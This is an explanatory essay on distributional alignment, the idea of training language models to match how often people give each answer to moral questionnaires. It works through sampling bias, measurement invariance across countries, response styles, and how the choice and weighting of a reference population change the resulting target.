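# Matching the distribution of human answers to moral questionnaires as an alignment target for language models

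## What it means to match a distribution of moral answers

Companies that train language models shape how the models answer moral questions, whether or not they intend to. Distributional alignment is one way to choose what those answers will be like. Developers choose a human population, measure how often its members give each possible answer to a question, and train the model to give each answer about as often. Questionnaires that psychologists have long used to measure moral outlook are a source of suitable questions, because people's answers to them differ widely.

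One questionnaire item is the statement that everyone has a duty to defend their country when it calls on them. Respondents rate how well it describes their own view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). In a hypothetical population, 10 per cent choose 1, 15 per cent choose 2, 20 per cent choose 3, 30 per cent choose 4 and 25 per cent choose 5.

Under single-target alignment, the developer picks one answer as best and trains the model towards it. The developer could pick the most common answer, which is 4, or aim for the average, 3.45, which is not on the form. A developer with firm views on patriotism might want a 5 or a 1. If the developer picks 4, the finished model answers 4 practically every time, although 70 per cent of the population answered something else. A model that matches the distribution would answer 1 about 100 times over 1,000 separate conversations, 2 about 150 times,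 3 about 200 times, 4 about 300 times and 5 about 250 times.

Matching the distribution is a different goal from agreeing with individual people. The model that always answers 4 agrees with a randomly chosen respondent 30 per cent of the time, while the matching model does so only 22.5 per cent of the time (the sum of the squared shares), because its answer and the respondent's vary independently. Matching the distribution is also harder than matching the average. A model that answers 3 in 55 per cent of conversations and 4 in the other 45 per cent matches the population's average of 3.45 exactly, but it never gives the answers of the people who chose 1, 2 or 5.

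### The definition and its two neighbours

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) formally defined this property in *Position* and called it distributional pluralism. A model has it, relative to a stated reference population, when it is as likely as that population to give any particular response to a prompt. They were objecting to the usual practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. They argued that this practice implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

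Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, put the definition into a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer and g is the declared reference population. P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer, and P_H is the probability that a member of the population gives it. For the item about defending one's country, the values of P_H for the five possible answers are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The right-hand side of the formula is undefined without g, so the claim that a model "matches human values" is incomplete until someone specifies which humans. P_H is also an estimate from a sample, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, and is subject to the sample's errors.

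If 97 per cent of a population gives the same answer to a question, a matching model gives that answer 97 per cent of the time. A model with more varied answers would be a worse match, so the definition does not favour variety for its own sake. The formula also treats each question separately, so it specifies how often each answer appears but not which answers to different questions appear together.

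Sorensen and colleagues describe this property alongside two others that are also called pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window of politically acceptable opinion, presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, reasons consistently from that priority. A distributional model gives each of the three positions as often as residents hold it, which is 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time in this invented example.

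An Overton reply shows a user several views at once, though not necessarily how many people hold each. A distributionally matched model shows a user one view per conversation, and the range of views appears only across conversations, so no single user can see it.

### The questionnaires

Two of the four instruments that matter most here come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgement grows out of several distinct kinds of intuitive concern that are available in every society but that each culture builds on differently. The original list had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Proponents of the theory were arguing against accounts that reduce morality to a single concern, such as justice or harm.

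| Questionnaire | Items and answer scale | What it scores | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 2011 (MFQ-30) | 15 ratings of relevance and 15 of agreement, on six-point scales | Five foundations, six items each | Relevance: whether someone suffered emotionally. Agreement: chastity is a valuable virtue |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, 2023 (MFQ-2) | 36 statements, from 1 (does not describe me) to 5 (describes me extremely well) | Six foundations, six items each | Harder workers should end up with more money |
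| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 40 short portraits of people, rated for likeness to oneself on a six-point scale | Ten basic values | A person who prizes new ideas and likes to do things in their own way |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Impartial beneficence (five items) and instrumental harm (four) | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it yields the information needed to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds |

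A foundation score is the respondent's average, or sometimes total, over the items for one foundation. Even this simple step has a trap in it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, the 2023 paper that introduced the MFQ-2, coded the older questionnaire's answers from 0 to 5, while *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* coded them from 1 to 6. A developer who pooled published averages without checking would move part of the target by a full point. (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, the kind of society that supplies most psychology samples.)

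The relevance half of the MFQ-30 measures how much weight respondents give a consideration, not what they conclude from it. In the wording that *Future of nature, our future* reproduces, the top rating means that the consideration is among the most important factors when the respondent judges right and wrong. Two people can both give emotional suffering the top rating and disagree about euthanasia, so matching the human answers to every relevance item would not constrain a model's judgements of particular cases. The agreement half does not fully solve this problem. The questionnaire's developers meant its statements to capture judgements in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that they are general too. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format from the MFQ-2, saying that it had lowered the consistency of the scores and confused some researchers.

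The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include security, tradition, benevolence, power and hedonism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values tend to conflict. Because some people find nearly every portrait rather like themselves, researchers commonly subtract a respondent's overall average from each value score to show that person's priorities among the values. A model that matched human answers to each portrait separately could therefore miss these priorities entirely.

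Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximises everyone's well-being, counted impartially. They found that this leaning has two separate parts in the general public. One is impartial beneficence, the demand to help strangers even at great personal sacrifice, and the other is instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to help more. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on the first and lower on the second. A middling overall score can belong to someone who would give away a kidney and never harm anyone, or to someone who would keep the kidney but harm some people to help more.

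### Scales without a correct score

Unlike an arithmetic test, these questionnaires have no answer key, because their makers wanted to describe how people differ. Kahane and colleagues wanted to measure the degree to which people lean utilitarian. Carron, Blanc and colleagues, who tested a French version of the measure on 552 people in *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (2023), likewise describe a spectrum of moral inclinations rather than a division into utilitarians and others. Their respondents averaged 4.10 on impartial beneficence and 3.19 on instrumental harm, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 1.17 and 1.26 on the seven-point scale.

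In the 19 national samples that Atari and colleagues collected, average loyalty scores on the MFQ-2 ranged from 2.66 in Japan to 4.42 in Egypt. In New Zealand the average was 3.22 and the standard deviation 1.00, so people within one country also differed widely. The questionnaire gives no reason to treat any of these scores as ideal, so whichever one a developer chose would look like the developer's own taste. The spread of human answers looks more attractive as a target because it can be measured whatever the developer thinks about loyalty.

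The scales have no answer key because psychologists did not need one for their purposes. The lack of a key makes matching attractive, but it does not show that every answer to the item about torture is equally good, or establish whether matching is morally neutral.

### What the scales leave out

A language model can match human answers only on the moral concerns that a questionnaire measures. The founders of moral foundations theory have never claimed that their list is complete, and they have written that there might be five foundations, or 74, or 122. Liberty is a well-known candidate that neither version of the MFQ scores. *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports* had to add nine items to the MFQ-30 to include it. The five-part structure is also in doubt. *Remapping the foundations of morality* tested the existing models of how the MFQ-30's items group together and found that they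 fit people's answers poorly.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire covers aims in life, several of which, such as pleasure and achievement, are hardly moral, and it contains no judgement that an act is wrong. The Oxford scale is deliberately narrow. Kahane and colleagues call its construct "not a general taxonomy of possible moral views", and a low score does not distinguish a Kantian from a libertarian or a religious traditionalist. They tested items on truth-telling and promise-keeping but removed them, partly because the items fitted the statistical model badly and partly because few people of any persuasion think lying is never permissible. None of the four instruments has a separate score for honesty, which is a serious gap for a system whose users rely on what it tells them, even if it matches all four perfectly.

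What a questionnaire's scores measure depends on how it divides moral concerns into categories, as fairness shows. The MFQ-30 has a single fairness score, based on items that include a rating of how much it matters whether someone acted unfairly, and the statement that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. A person who thinks high taxes are unfair to people who work hard may give the first a top rating and reject the second. The MFQ-2 replaces this score with two, one for equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and one for proportionality (reward in line with merit or contribution).

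Atari and colleagues found that equality and proportionality were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.21 across the 19 countries. They also gave the old and new questionnaires to 1,410 people, most of them American. The old fairness score correlated at 0.33 with equality, 0.20 with proportionality, and 0.45 with the new care score. A model matched to the old fairness score would therefore be only weakly matched to people's views on either equality or proportionality.

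In *The immorality of too much money*, Trager and Atari (2025) asked 4,351 people in 20 countries whether it is morally wrong to have too much money. People with stronger equality concerns condemned excessive wealth more. People with stronger proportionality concerns condemned it less, after the researchers controlled for religiosity, political ideology and other differences. A single fairness score combines these two concerns even though they predict opposite answers to this question, so matching that score gives little guidance on how a model should answer it.

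Splitting the score means a model also has to match how the two concerns combine in the same person. In Belgium, the correlation between equality and proportionality was −0.04, so a model that drew its answers on the two independently would come close to the Belgian pattern. In the United Arab Emirates, where the correlation was 0.47, the same procedure would still reproduce the answers to each item but would produce too many simulated people who care about one kind of fairness and not the other.

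### Simulating respondents and setting values

Researchers have two quite different reasons to want a model whose answers follow a human distribution. One is simulation, which covers all the applications that Sorensen and colleagues list for distributional pluralism: piloting surveys, modelling the views of a population, and studying the internet as a cultural record. A sociologist testing a draft questionnaire needs the model to express ugly opinions as often as people do, so leaving them out would be an error.

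The other reason to match a distribution of human answers is to set the values that a deployed model expresses to its users. Sorensen and colleagues say that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values, but the limits they place on distributional pluralism apply most strongly to this use. A model that matches the distribution will often give a common opinion even when it is harmful, unless developers first restrict the model to a range of reasonable answers. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious reference population. Many open-ended requests have no human answer frequencies to match, and randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

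Distributional alignment, as a rival to single-target alignment, is a proposal about how deployed models should answer, and success at simulating a population does not settle whether to adopt it. A model may predict perfectly that 10 per cent of a population rejects any duty to defend the country, but that accuracy does not establish whether the model should present this view as its own to one in ten users who ask about conscription.

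## Whom the published norms describe, and whether the questions mean the same to them

A developer who wants a model to match human answers will usually start with answers that psychologists have already collected. The developer needs to know who gave those answers, in what language, and whether they came to the questionnaire through a website, a survey firm or a university. The developer also needs to know whether a rating of 4 means the same thing in one group as in another.

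### The WEIRD critique

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists were making claims about all of humanity based on samples from WEIRD societies. They argued that people across the world differ a good deal in the traits under study, and that people from WEIRD societies are often at one end of the human range, which makes them an especially poor guide to everyone else.

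In moral psychology, the narrowness affected the questions as well as the respondents. Trager and Atari note that Western research on fairness has dealt almost exclusively with justice and individual well-being, whereas anthropologists working elsewhere found moral codes that also involve hierarchy and purity. Atari and colleagues give the example of Brahmins in India who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A questionnaire about harm and justice has no item for recording that judgement.

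Moral foundations theory also covers loyalty, authority and purity, and answers to the MFQ-2 show how much scores on these foundations depend on the country sampled. Across 19 national samples, people in countries culturally further from the United States tended to score higher. The tendency was strongest for purity, which had a correlation of 0.43 with cultural distance. Average purity was 2.51 in Ireland and 4.19 in Egypt, so a model that matched the Irish average would be about 1.7 points too low for Egyptians, on a scale that spans four points.

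Atari and colleagues object to studies that use the acronym to divide the world into WEIRD societies and the rest. They prefer a continuous index of cultural distance from the United States, which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2020. A value of 0 means that two populations are identical, and 1 is the maximum. France is at 0.079, Mexico at 0.077 and South Africa at 0.076. The margins of error overlap, so the three countries are about equally far from the United States, although a two-way split would normally count only France as WEIRD. Japan, a rich industrial democracy, is further away, at 0.115.

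A single index is also crude, because two countries can be equally far from the United States in different directions. Nigeria, at 0.130, is only slightly further away than Japan, yet Nigerians averaged 4.21 on authority and Japanese respondents 2.67. Japan had the lowest average of all 19 countries on every foundation except purity. If a developer adds "non-Western data" to balance an American data set, the direction in which the target moves will therefore depend on which countries the data come from.

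### Four collections of answers

The main collections that a developer could use differ more in how people came to be in them than in what they contain.

| Collection | People | Recruitment and date | Language | Main skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-30 volunteers | 348,660 in 67 countries by 2020 | Visitors to YourMorals.org; first major analysis in 2011 | English in the 2011 sample | American, white, highly educated, interested in the subject |
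| MFQ-2 validation | 3,902 in 19 countries | Qualtrics online panels, May 2021 | Six languages | Internet users; only about 205 people per country |
| 20-nation MFQ-2 data | 4,351 | Qualtrics online panels; published 2025 | The same six languages | As above, with 449 Americans added |
| 48-country MFQ-2 data | 90,802 | Online; published 2026 | Local languages in a nine-country follow-up | Connected and probably educated people |

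Jesse Graham and colleagues validated the MFQ-30 in 2011 on visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people fill in questionnaires and get feedback about themselves. About 80 per cent were from the United States, 87 per cent were white and 63 per cent were men. Their average education was between a completed college degree and some graduate study. Unlike most people, they had also sought out a questionnaire about their own morals.

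*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* reports that the site's collection later grew to 348,660 people, of whom 262,629, or three-quarters, were American. The size of the sample makes the estimates precise without making them representative. The site's foreign visitors don't solve this problem. Graham and colleagues compared Eastern with Western respondents, but Atari and colleagues point out that the Eastern respondents had also found a Western academic website and answered in English.

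Atari and colleagues recruited much more carefully for the MFQ-2. The survey firm Qualtrics recruited about 205 people in each of 19 countries, with quotas for age, gender and political orientation, and translators put the questions into local languages. However, Belgians and Swiss answered in French, a minority language in both countries, and Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans answered in English. The published list gives Spanish as the survey language for Morocco, so either the list has a misprint or the Moroccan sample was very unusual. The Egyptian and Irish respondents had the same average age, 44.8, although Egypt's population is far younger than Ireland's.

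The small size of the national samples is a bigger problem for matching a distribution than for estimating an average. If 30 per cent of a country would choose a given answer, a random sample of 205 people can easily put the share between 24 and 36 per cent. The same project includes larger samples of about 515 people each from the United States, Ecuador and China. In January 2021 these participants answered the 71 candidate items from which the final questionnaire was chosen. The project's Iranian sample is much weaker. The team advertised on social media and stopped at 100 people, half the planned number, partly because economic sanctions prevented it from paying participants.

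The 20-nation data that Trager and Atari used are almost certainly not independent of the validation study's data. Without the 449 Americans, 3,902 people remain, exactly the number in the validation study. They come from the same 19 countries, and both papers have samples of 205 in fourteen countries, 206 in three and 207 in two. A developer who trained a model on one set and tested it on the other would be testing it mostly on the people it had trained on. For what seem to be the same respondents, Trager and Atari list quotas for gender, education and age, while Atari and colleagues list quotas for age, gender and political orientation. A developer would therefore have to check the raw data to find out whether the samples reflect each country's level of education.

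*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest MFQ-2 collection and uses it to test models' guesses about the average person in 48 countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) gives the collection's size as 90,802 people, an average of about 1,900 per country, but the preprint's abstract gave 93,198, so anyone who uses the data should record which version they have. The researchers used World Bank figures to weight the answers so that each country's respondents matched its population by age and sex. To rule out language bias, they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, with questionnaires in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. This suggests that some people in the main survey did not answer in their own language.

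### Who answers an online survey

Survey respondents in Lagos or Cairo may differ from most people in their countries. Dolan reports that the 48-country sample may over-represent people who are more educated or more globally connected than their compatriots. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), Atari and colleagues similarly warned that the respondents in their own panels had enough education to complete a survey online. University samples are narrower still. In Pakistan, *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* included only people who could read English and had at least 12 years of education.

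Weighting by age and sex does not remove this kind of skew. Suppose that 20 per cent of a country's adults have a degree, but 80 per cent of an online sample do, and that 30 per cent of graduates and 60 per cent of other adults say that the item on chastity describes them extremely well. The true share for the country is 54 per cent, but the share in the sample is 36 per cent. If graduates make up most of every age and sex group in the sample, weighting by age and sex barely reduces the error.

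A sample's religious mix can distort a target in the same way. Religious affiliation accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in purity scores among the Christian, Muslim and non-religious respondents of the 19-country study. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. A sample that matched the population's ages but not its religious mix would give a badly wrong target for purity.

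### Three levels of measurement invariance

Even a perfectly representative sample leaves open whether an item measures the same thing in different groups. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they usually test it with a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer to one item, and η is the strength of the underlying concern, such as loyalty, which nobody observes directly. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the concern rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers fit this model to several groups at once, then require more and more of its parts to be equal across groups.

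Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same foundations in every group. A researcher who finds it can say that loyalty is a recognisable, separate concern in both Kenya and France, but cannot compare any numbers between the two countries.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across groups. Researchers can then compare how moral concerns relate to other variables, for example whether concern for purity rises more steeply with religiosity in Kenya than in France.

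Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers can compare averages only when it holds. Suppose people in two countries are equally loyal, but one country has conscription, and its citizens read the item about defending one's country as a question about obeying the law. If that reading raises the item's intercept from 3.0 to 3.6, that country's average will be 0.6 points higher than the other's.

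*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) describes a disagreement among methodologists about how much invariance is necessary. When researchers compare raw scores rather than estimates of η, strict methodologists also require equal leftover variation (the spread of ε) across groups. More permissive methodologists argue that configural or metric invariance is enough for many psychological questions, and that rigid criteria lead researchers to discard meaningful findings.

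For distributional alignment, the level of invariance required depends on how the developer uses the data. A developer who only wants to reproduce how Kenyans fill in the questionnaire needs no invariance between countries, because this involves no comparison with another country. Pooling Kenyan and French answers into a single reference distribution does need invariance, because it counts a 5 from Nairobi and a 5 from Lyon as the same view. Claiming that a model matched to Kenya is more loyal than one matched to France needs scalar invariance.

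### What the tests have found

The MFQ-30 does poorly on these tests. Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States in which it failed at all three levels, including the basic structure. In the American answers, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, while in the Iranian answers all five were densely connected. Translation was part of the problem. For example, the researchers had difficulty translating an item about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural.

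De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, observe that two larger studies of the questionnaire's 20-item short form seem to contradict each other. One covered 8,055 students in 27 countries, surveyed in 2012. The researchers divided the countries at random into three sets of nine so that they could revise the model on one set and test it on another. In all nine countries of the first set, the standard five-foundation model produced impossible estimates, with correlations between foundations above 1. This usually means that the answers distinguish fewer separate concerns than the model assumes.

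A revised model ran in six of the next nine countries, but it fit poorly, and the fit worsened as the researchers required more of the model to be equal across countries. The comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.870 when only the structure had to be the same, 0.819 with equal loadings and 0.621 with equal intercepts. Researchers usually want at least 0.95, though they may accept 0.90. In the last nine countries, the revised model ran in only two, and a modified version in three. The researchers acknowledged that larger samples, the full questionnaire or a random item order might have given better results. However, two other psychological questionnaires had performed better with the same set of samples, so the respondents were probably not the main problem.

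Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, using data from 30 societies. They found the five foundations in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, but with different loadings. Atari and colleagues criticise them for relying on that two-way split. The criticism has some merit, because two large groups of countries can look alike on average while the countries within them differ.

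The two studies disagree about whether the short form has the same structure everywhere. This matters less to a developer than it might seem, because neither study found equal loadings, so neither supports comparing average scores between countries.

Invariance can also fail within a single country. When Davis and colleagues compared Black and White American college students in 2016, the loadings were equal but the intercepts were not. De Buck and Pauwels gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students in Ghent and could not get the five-foundation model to run. They used a three-factor model instead, but it fitted badly (0.72 on the same index), and they rejected equal loadings for men and women. A single national target can therefore mix groups who read the items differently.

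The MFQ-2 is a clear improvement. Its six-foundation structure fitted the 19 countries tolerably, with a comparative fit index of 0.896. To test loadings and intercepts, Atari and colleagues used a method called alignment, which does not demand exact equality. It looks for a solution in which most values are nearly equal across countries and only a few differ by much. By a common rule of thumb, at most 25 per cent of the values may differ. The loadings passed easily. The percentages of intercepts that differed were:

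| Foundation | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Each foundation has six items measured in 19 countries, which gives 114 intercepts. Loyalty passed with 28 deviations and would have failed with 29. Purity failed outright, and its most problematic item was the statement that the human body is like a temple, with something sacred inside. Purity also rises more steeply than any other foundation with cultural distance from the United States, so the largest difference between cultures appears on the scale that compares them least reliably.

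Wild and colleagues tested the MFQ-2 in Ghana, which was not among the original 19 countries. They re-analysed answers that 1,049 trainee teachers at a university there had given on paper, in English, between May and July 2022. The six-foundation model fitted very well, with a comparative fit index of 0.980, and men's and women's answers met even the strict standard. But the items within some foundations were not consistent with one another. On a measure of consistency that should exceed 0.70, purity scored only 0.55, whereas the lowest score for any foundation in the 19 countries was 0.73. The results support using the questionnaire among Ghanaian students, with reservations about purity. They do not support comparing Ghanaians with people elsewhere, because Wild and colleagues did not test whether the questionnaire works the same way in Ghana as in any other country.

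An example from Pakistan shows one way such figures can arise. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* reports that respondents who agreed more strongly with the MFQ-30 item that it can never be right to kill a human being tended to score lower on two other care items, about cruelty and compassion. Its explanation is that many Pakistanis may consider some killings justified while caring a great deal about cruelty and compassion. Adding these items into one care score therefore counts the belief that some killings are justified as a lack of care.

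Researchers often compare countries even when tests of measurement invariance do not support the comparison. Lee, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, asked 524 health workers in California, urban France and urban China how far they saw drug misuse in moral terms. Only configural invariance held, which is not enough to compare averages, and they warned that the scale worked somewhat differently in each place. They still reported that the Chinese respondents moralised drug misuse more than the others. That may be true, but a developer who uses published country averages without checking for invariance will rely on many comparisons of this kind.

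### Habits of answering

Intercepts can differ because people understand an item differently, or because they have different response styles, which are ways of using the answer scale whatever the item is about. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Some avoid the ends of the scale, so they report a strong view as a 4 rather than a 5. Others judge themselves against the people around them. For example, a man whose brothers all visit their parents every day may rate his own respect for his parents as a 3, although he would rate the same conduct as a 5 in a society where families are less close.

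Survey researchers had warned Atari and colleagues about problems with agree–disagree scales, so respondents to the MFQ-2 instead rate how well each statement describes them. This change does not remove the habit of saying yes, and the questionnaire has no reversed statements to expose it. A higher rating on any of the 36 statements means more moral concern, so a person who endorses everything scores high on all six foundations.

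It is hard to tell whether the Ghanaian answers reflect conviction or a habit of agreeing. The trainee teachers averaged 4.31 on authority, 4.30 on loyalty and 4.20 on care. A model with one factor, a general tendency to endorse moral statements, fitted almost as well as the model with six (0.956 against 0.980). Habitual agreement would produce this pattern, but half the respondents were Akan and may sincerely hold all these concerns together, since Wild and colleagues describe Akan ethics as centred on both community and the protection of life. The relatively strong link between equality and proportionality in the United Arab Emirates is ambiguous in the same way.

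Japan and Egypt show how much can depend on the interpretation. Egypt's averages are higher on all six foundations, by between 1.23 and 1.76 points. One way to allow for response style is to subtract each country's overall average, which is 4.18 for Egypt and 2.73 for Japan. The gap in loyalty then shrinks from 1.76 points to 0.31. On care, Egypt scores 1.35 points higher before the subtraction, and Japan scores 0.10 higher after it. If the overall difference is only a habit of answering, the two countries have rather similar priorities, but if Egyptians feel more strongly about moral matters in general, the subtraction has removed a real difference.

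Training towards the raw answers assumes by default that a rating means the same thing in every population. The share of people who chose 5 doesn't show whether they chose it out of conviction, politeness or habit. If two populations hold the same views but only one avoids the ends of the scale, a model matched to that population will look more moderate than a model matched to the other. Ratings that people made by comparing themselves with others around them are a worse problem, because the model reproduces the rating without the comparison group needed to interpret it. Users will read all of these differences as differences in values.

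### Checks before adopting a data set

Some checks require only the documentation. The developer should find out how people were invited and paid, which language each person used, when they answered and whom the researchers excluded. Atari and colleagues, for example, removed everyone who failed any attention check, so careless respondents are missing from the MFQ-2 data. The developer should also compare the sample with census figures on education and religion as well as age and sex, and check whether it overlaps with any data set reserved for testing.

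Other checks require the individual answers. Within each group, the items of a foundation should correlate positively with one another (the Pakistani care items did not), and the scores should be reasonably consistent. The developer should then test for invariance between all the groups whose answers will be pooled or compared, including groups within one country. Signs of response style include identical ratings from one person for every statement and high correlations between largely unrelated foundations. These signs justify a closer look but, as the Ghanaian answers show, do not prove that people are answering by habit.

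If invariance between countries fails, the simplest response is for the developer to build a separate target for each country from its own answers, without pooling or averaging across countries or ranking the resulting models. This works even for purity, but it does not help a developer who needs one model for many countries, and it leaves each country's response style in its target.

A developer who has to compare or pool groups can drop the items that behave differently across them. The statement about the body as a temple is an obvious candidate, since it is also more closely related to authority than to purity in the 19-country data. The items on natural medicines and foul language are also only weakly related to purity. Without these three, however, the purity score would cover only chastity, virginity before marriage and unease about an acquaintance's sexual fetish, a much narrower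 concern. De Buck and Pauwels consider it debatable to delete items until a test succeeds. A developer who does so should at least report what the remaining items cover.

The most ambitious remedy is to model response style directly, with a term for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Estimating that term requires information from outside the moral items, which can be collected, for example, by having everyone rate the same invented characters. If Japanese respondents rate an identically described character lower than Egyptians do, part of the gap in their ratings of themselves is probably style. The developer can then calculate what the answers would have been if everyone had used the scale in the same way, and train the language model on those. The adjusted target consists of answers that nobody gave, and it depends on the assumption that people rate invented characters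 as they rate themselves. If that assumption is wrong, the adjustment can remove some of the moral conviction that the developer set out to match.

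## Choosing the reference population and estimating its answers

Even a questionnaire that works equally well everywhere would not settle whose answers a model should match. Wu and Bodhwani separate this choice of human reference from the choice of objective, which specifies what a model should do with disagreement, such as reproduce it in proportion. They sort references into three classes: an aggregate population with no further division, a country or region, and a subgroup that shares one or more social traits. One survey can supply different targets, such as the answers of a whole country and those of people under 30.

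In the coded studies, the reference population for distributional work was a country or region ten times, a subgroup five times and an aggregate population three times. Countries are probably popular because they are convenient, as survey organisations already publish results by country.

### Six candidate populations

One option is to use all living adults as the reference population. If a model is available everywhere, nobody's view should count for more because of where they live. But when countries disagree widely, the pooled answer may fit almost none of them. Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of adults in Germany and Sweden called homosexuality morally unacceptable, against 96 per cent in Nigeria. A model matched to a pooled figure of, say, 40 per cent would call homosexuality unacceptable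 eight times as often as Swedes do and less than half as often as Nigerians do. Also, nobody has surveyed all living adults. The 25 countries do not include China, and Pew aims its national samples at adults outside institutions, which excludes groups such as prisoners.

The reference population could be the people of one country, who share laws and a public debate. Researchers can check a sample against census figures and don't have to compare answers across countries. But a national figure can hide large differences between groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 47 per cent of Israelis consider homosexuality unacceptable, but the share is 75 per cent among Muslims and 40 per cent among Jews. A model matched to the national figure would understate the share among the Muslim minority by 28 percentage points.

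**The model's users.** Users live with the model's answers, yet Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most users have little influence over how developers design the models. But current users are the people who could afford the product and liked it enough to stay. If a developer matches their views, people who disagree have one more reason to stay away, and the next survey of users will skew further toward those views.

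**The people affected by the answers.** When a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, its mistakes affect patients who never use it. Ziems and colleagues give this example and also count families, carers, insurers and hospital administrators among those affected. People affected by a model have a strong claim to be heard, and a hospital could survey its own patients. A general-purpose chatbot, however, may affect nearly everyone, and there is no list of those people to sample from. Ziems and colleagues concede that there is no formula for deciding which affected people to put first.

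**A demographic subgroup.** A tool built for one religious community should arguably reflect its members, not a nation in which they are a small minority. The developer can err by assuming that the group's label determines its opinions. Abortion is morally unacceptable to 93 per cent of Muslims in Indonesia but only 33 per cent of Muslims in Israel, so a reference population of "Muslims" is too vague without a country.

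**People who have deliberated.** A survey respondent may spend five seconds on a question they have never considered. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads briefing material, questions experts and argues in small groups before answering again. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) give a related reason for valuing deliberation, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue that people should be able to inspect and contest how an outcome was reached. But after a weekend of briefings, the participants are no longer typical of the public, and whoever wrote the briefings may have swayed their answers. Few people have taken part in such polls, and none of the published questionnaire norms come from them.

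Ratto and colleagues add domain experts and historically marginalised groups as possible reference populations. They warn that inequality shapes existing distributions of opinion, so matching one can reproduce old exclusions. In their view, deciding whom to include and how much each person counts is a policy choice that requires more than statistics. A later section discusses whether any such choice could be neutral.

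### How the weights can reverse a majority

A developer who combines several groups has to decide how much each one counts. Wu and Bodhwani write the combined distribution as a weighted sum:

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P_H(y | x, g)

The weight of group g is w_g, and the weights add up to 1. The formula works only if every person belongs to exactly one group, so it cannot combine figures for women with figures for Catholics.

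Suppose country X has 100 million people, and 70 per cent of them agree with an item. Countries Y and Z have 10 million people each, and 30 per cent of people in each agree.

| Rule | Weights for X, Y and Z | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally | 83.3, 8.3 and 8.3 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Each country counts equally | 33.3 per cent each | 43 per cent |
| Each user counts equally | 10, 45 and 45 per cent | 34 per cent |

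The matched model usually agrees with the item under the first rule and usually disagrees under the other two, even though each country's answers are the same under all three. Counting people equally lets X outvote the other two countries on everything. Counting countries equally gives one citizen of Y as much weight as ten citizens of X. The third figure also assumes that users in each country hold the same views as their compatriots.

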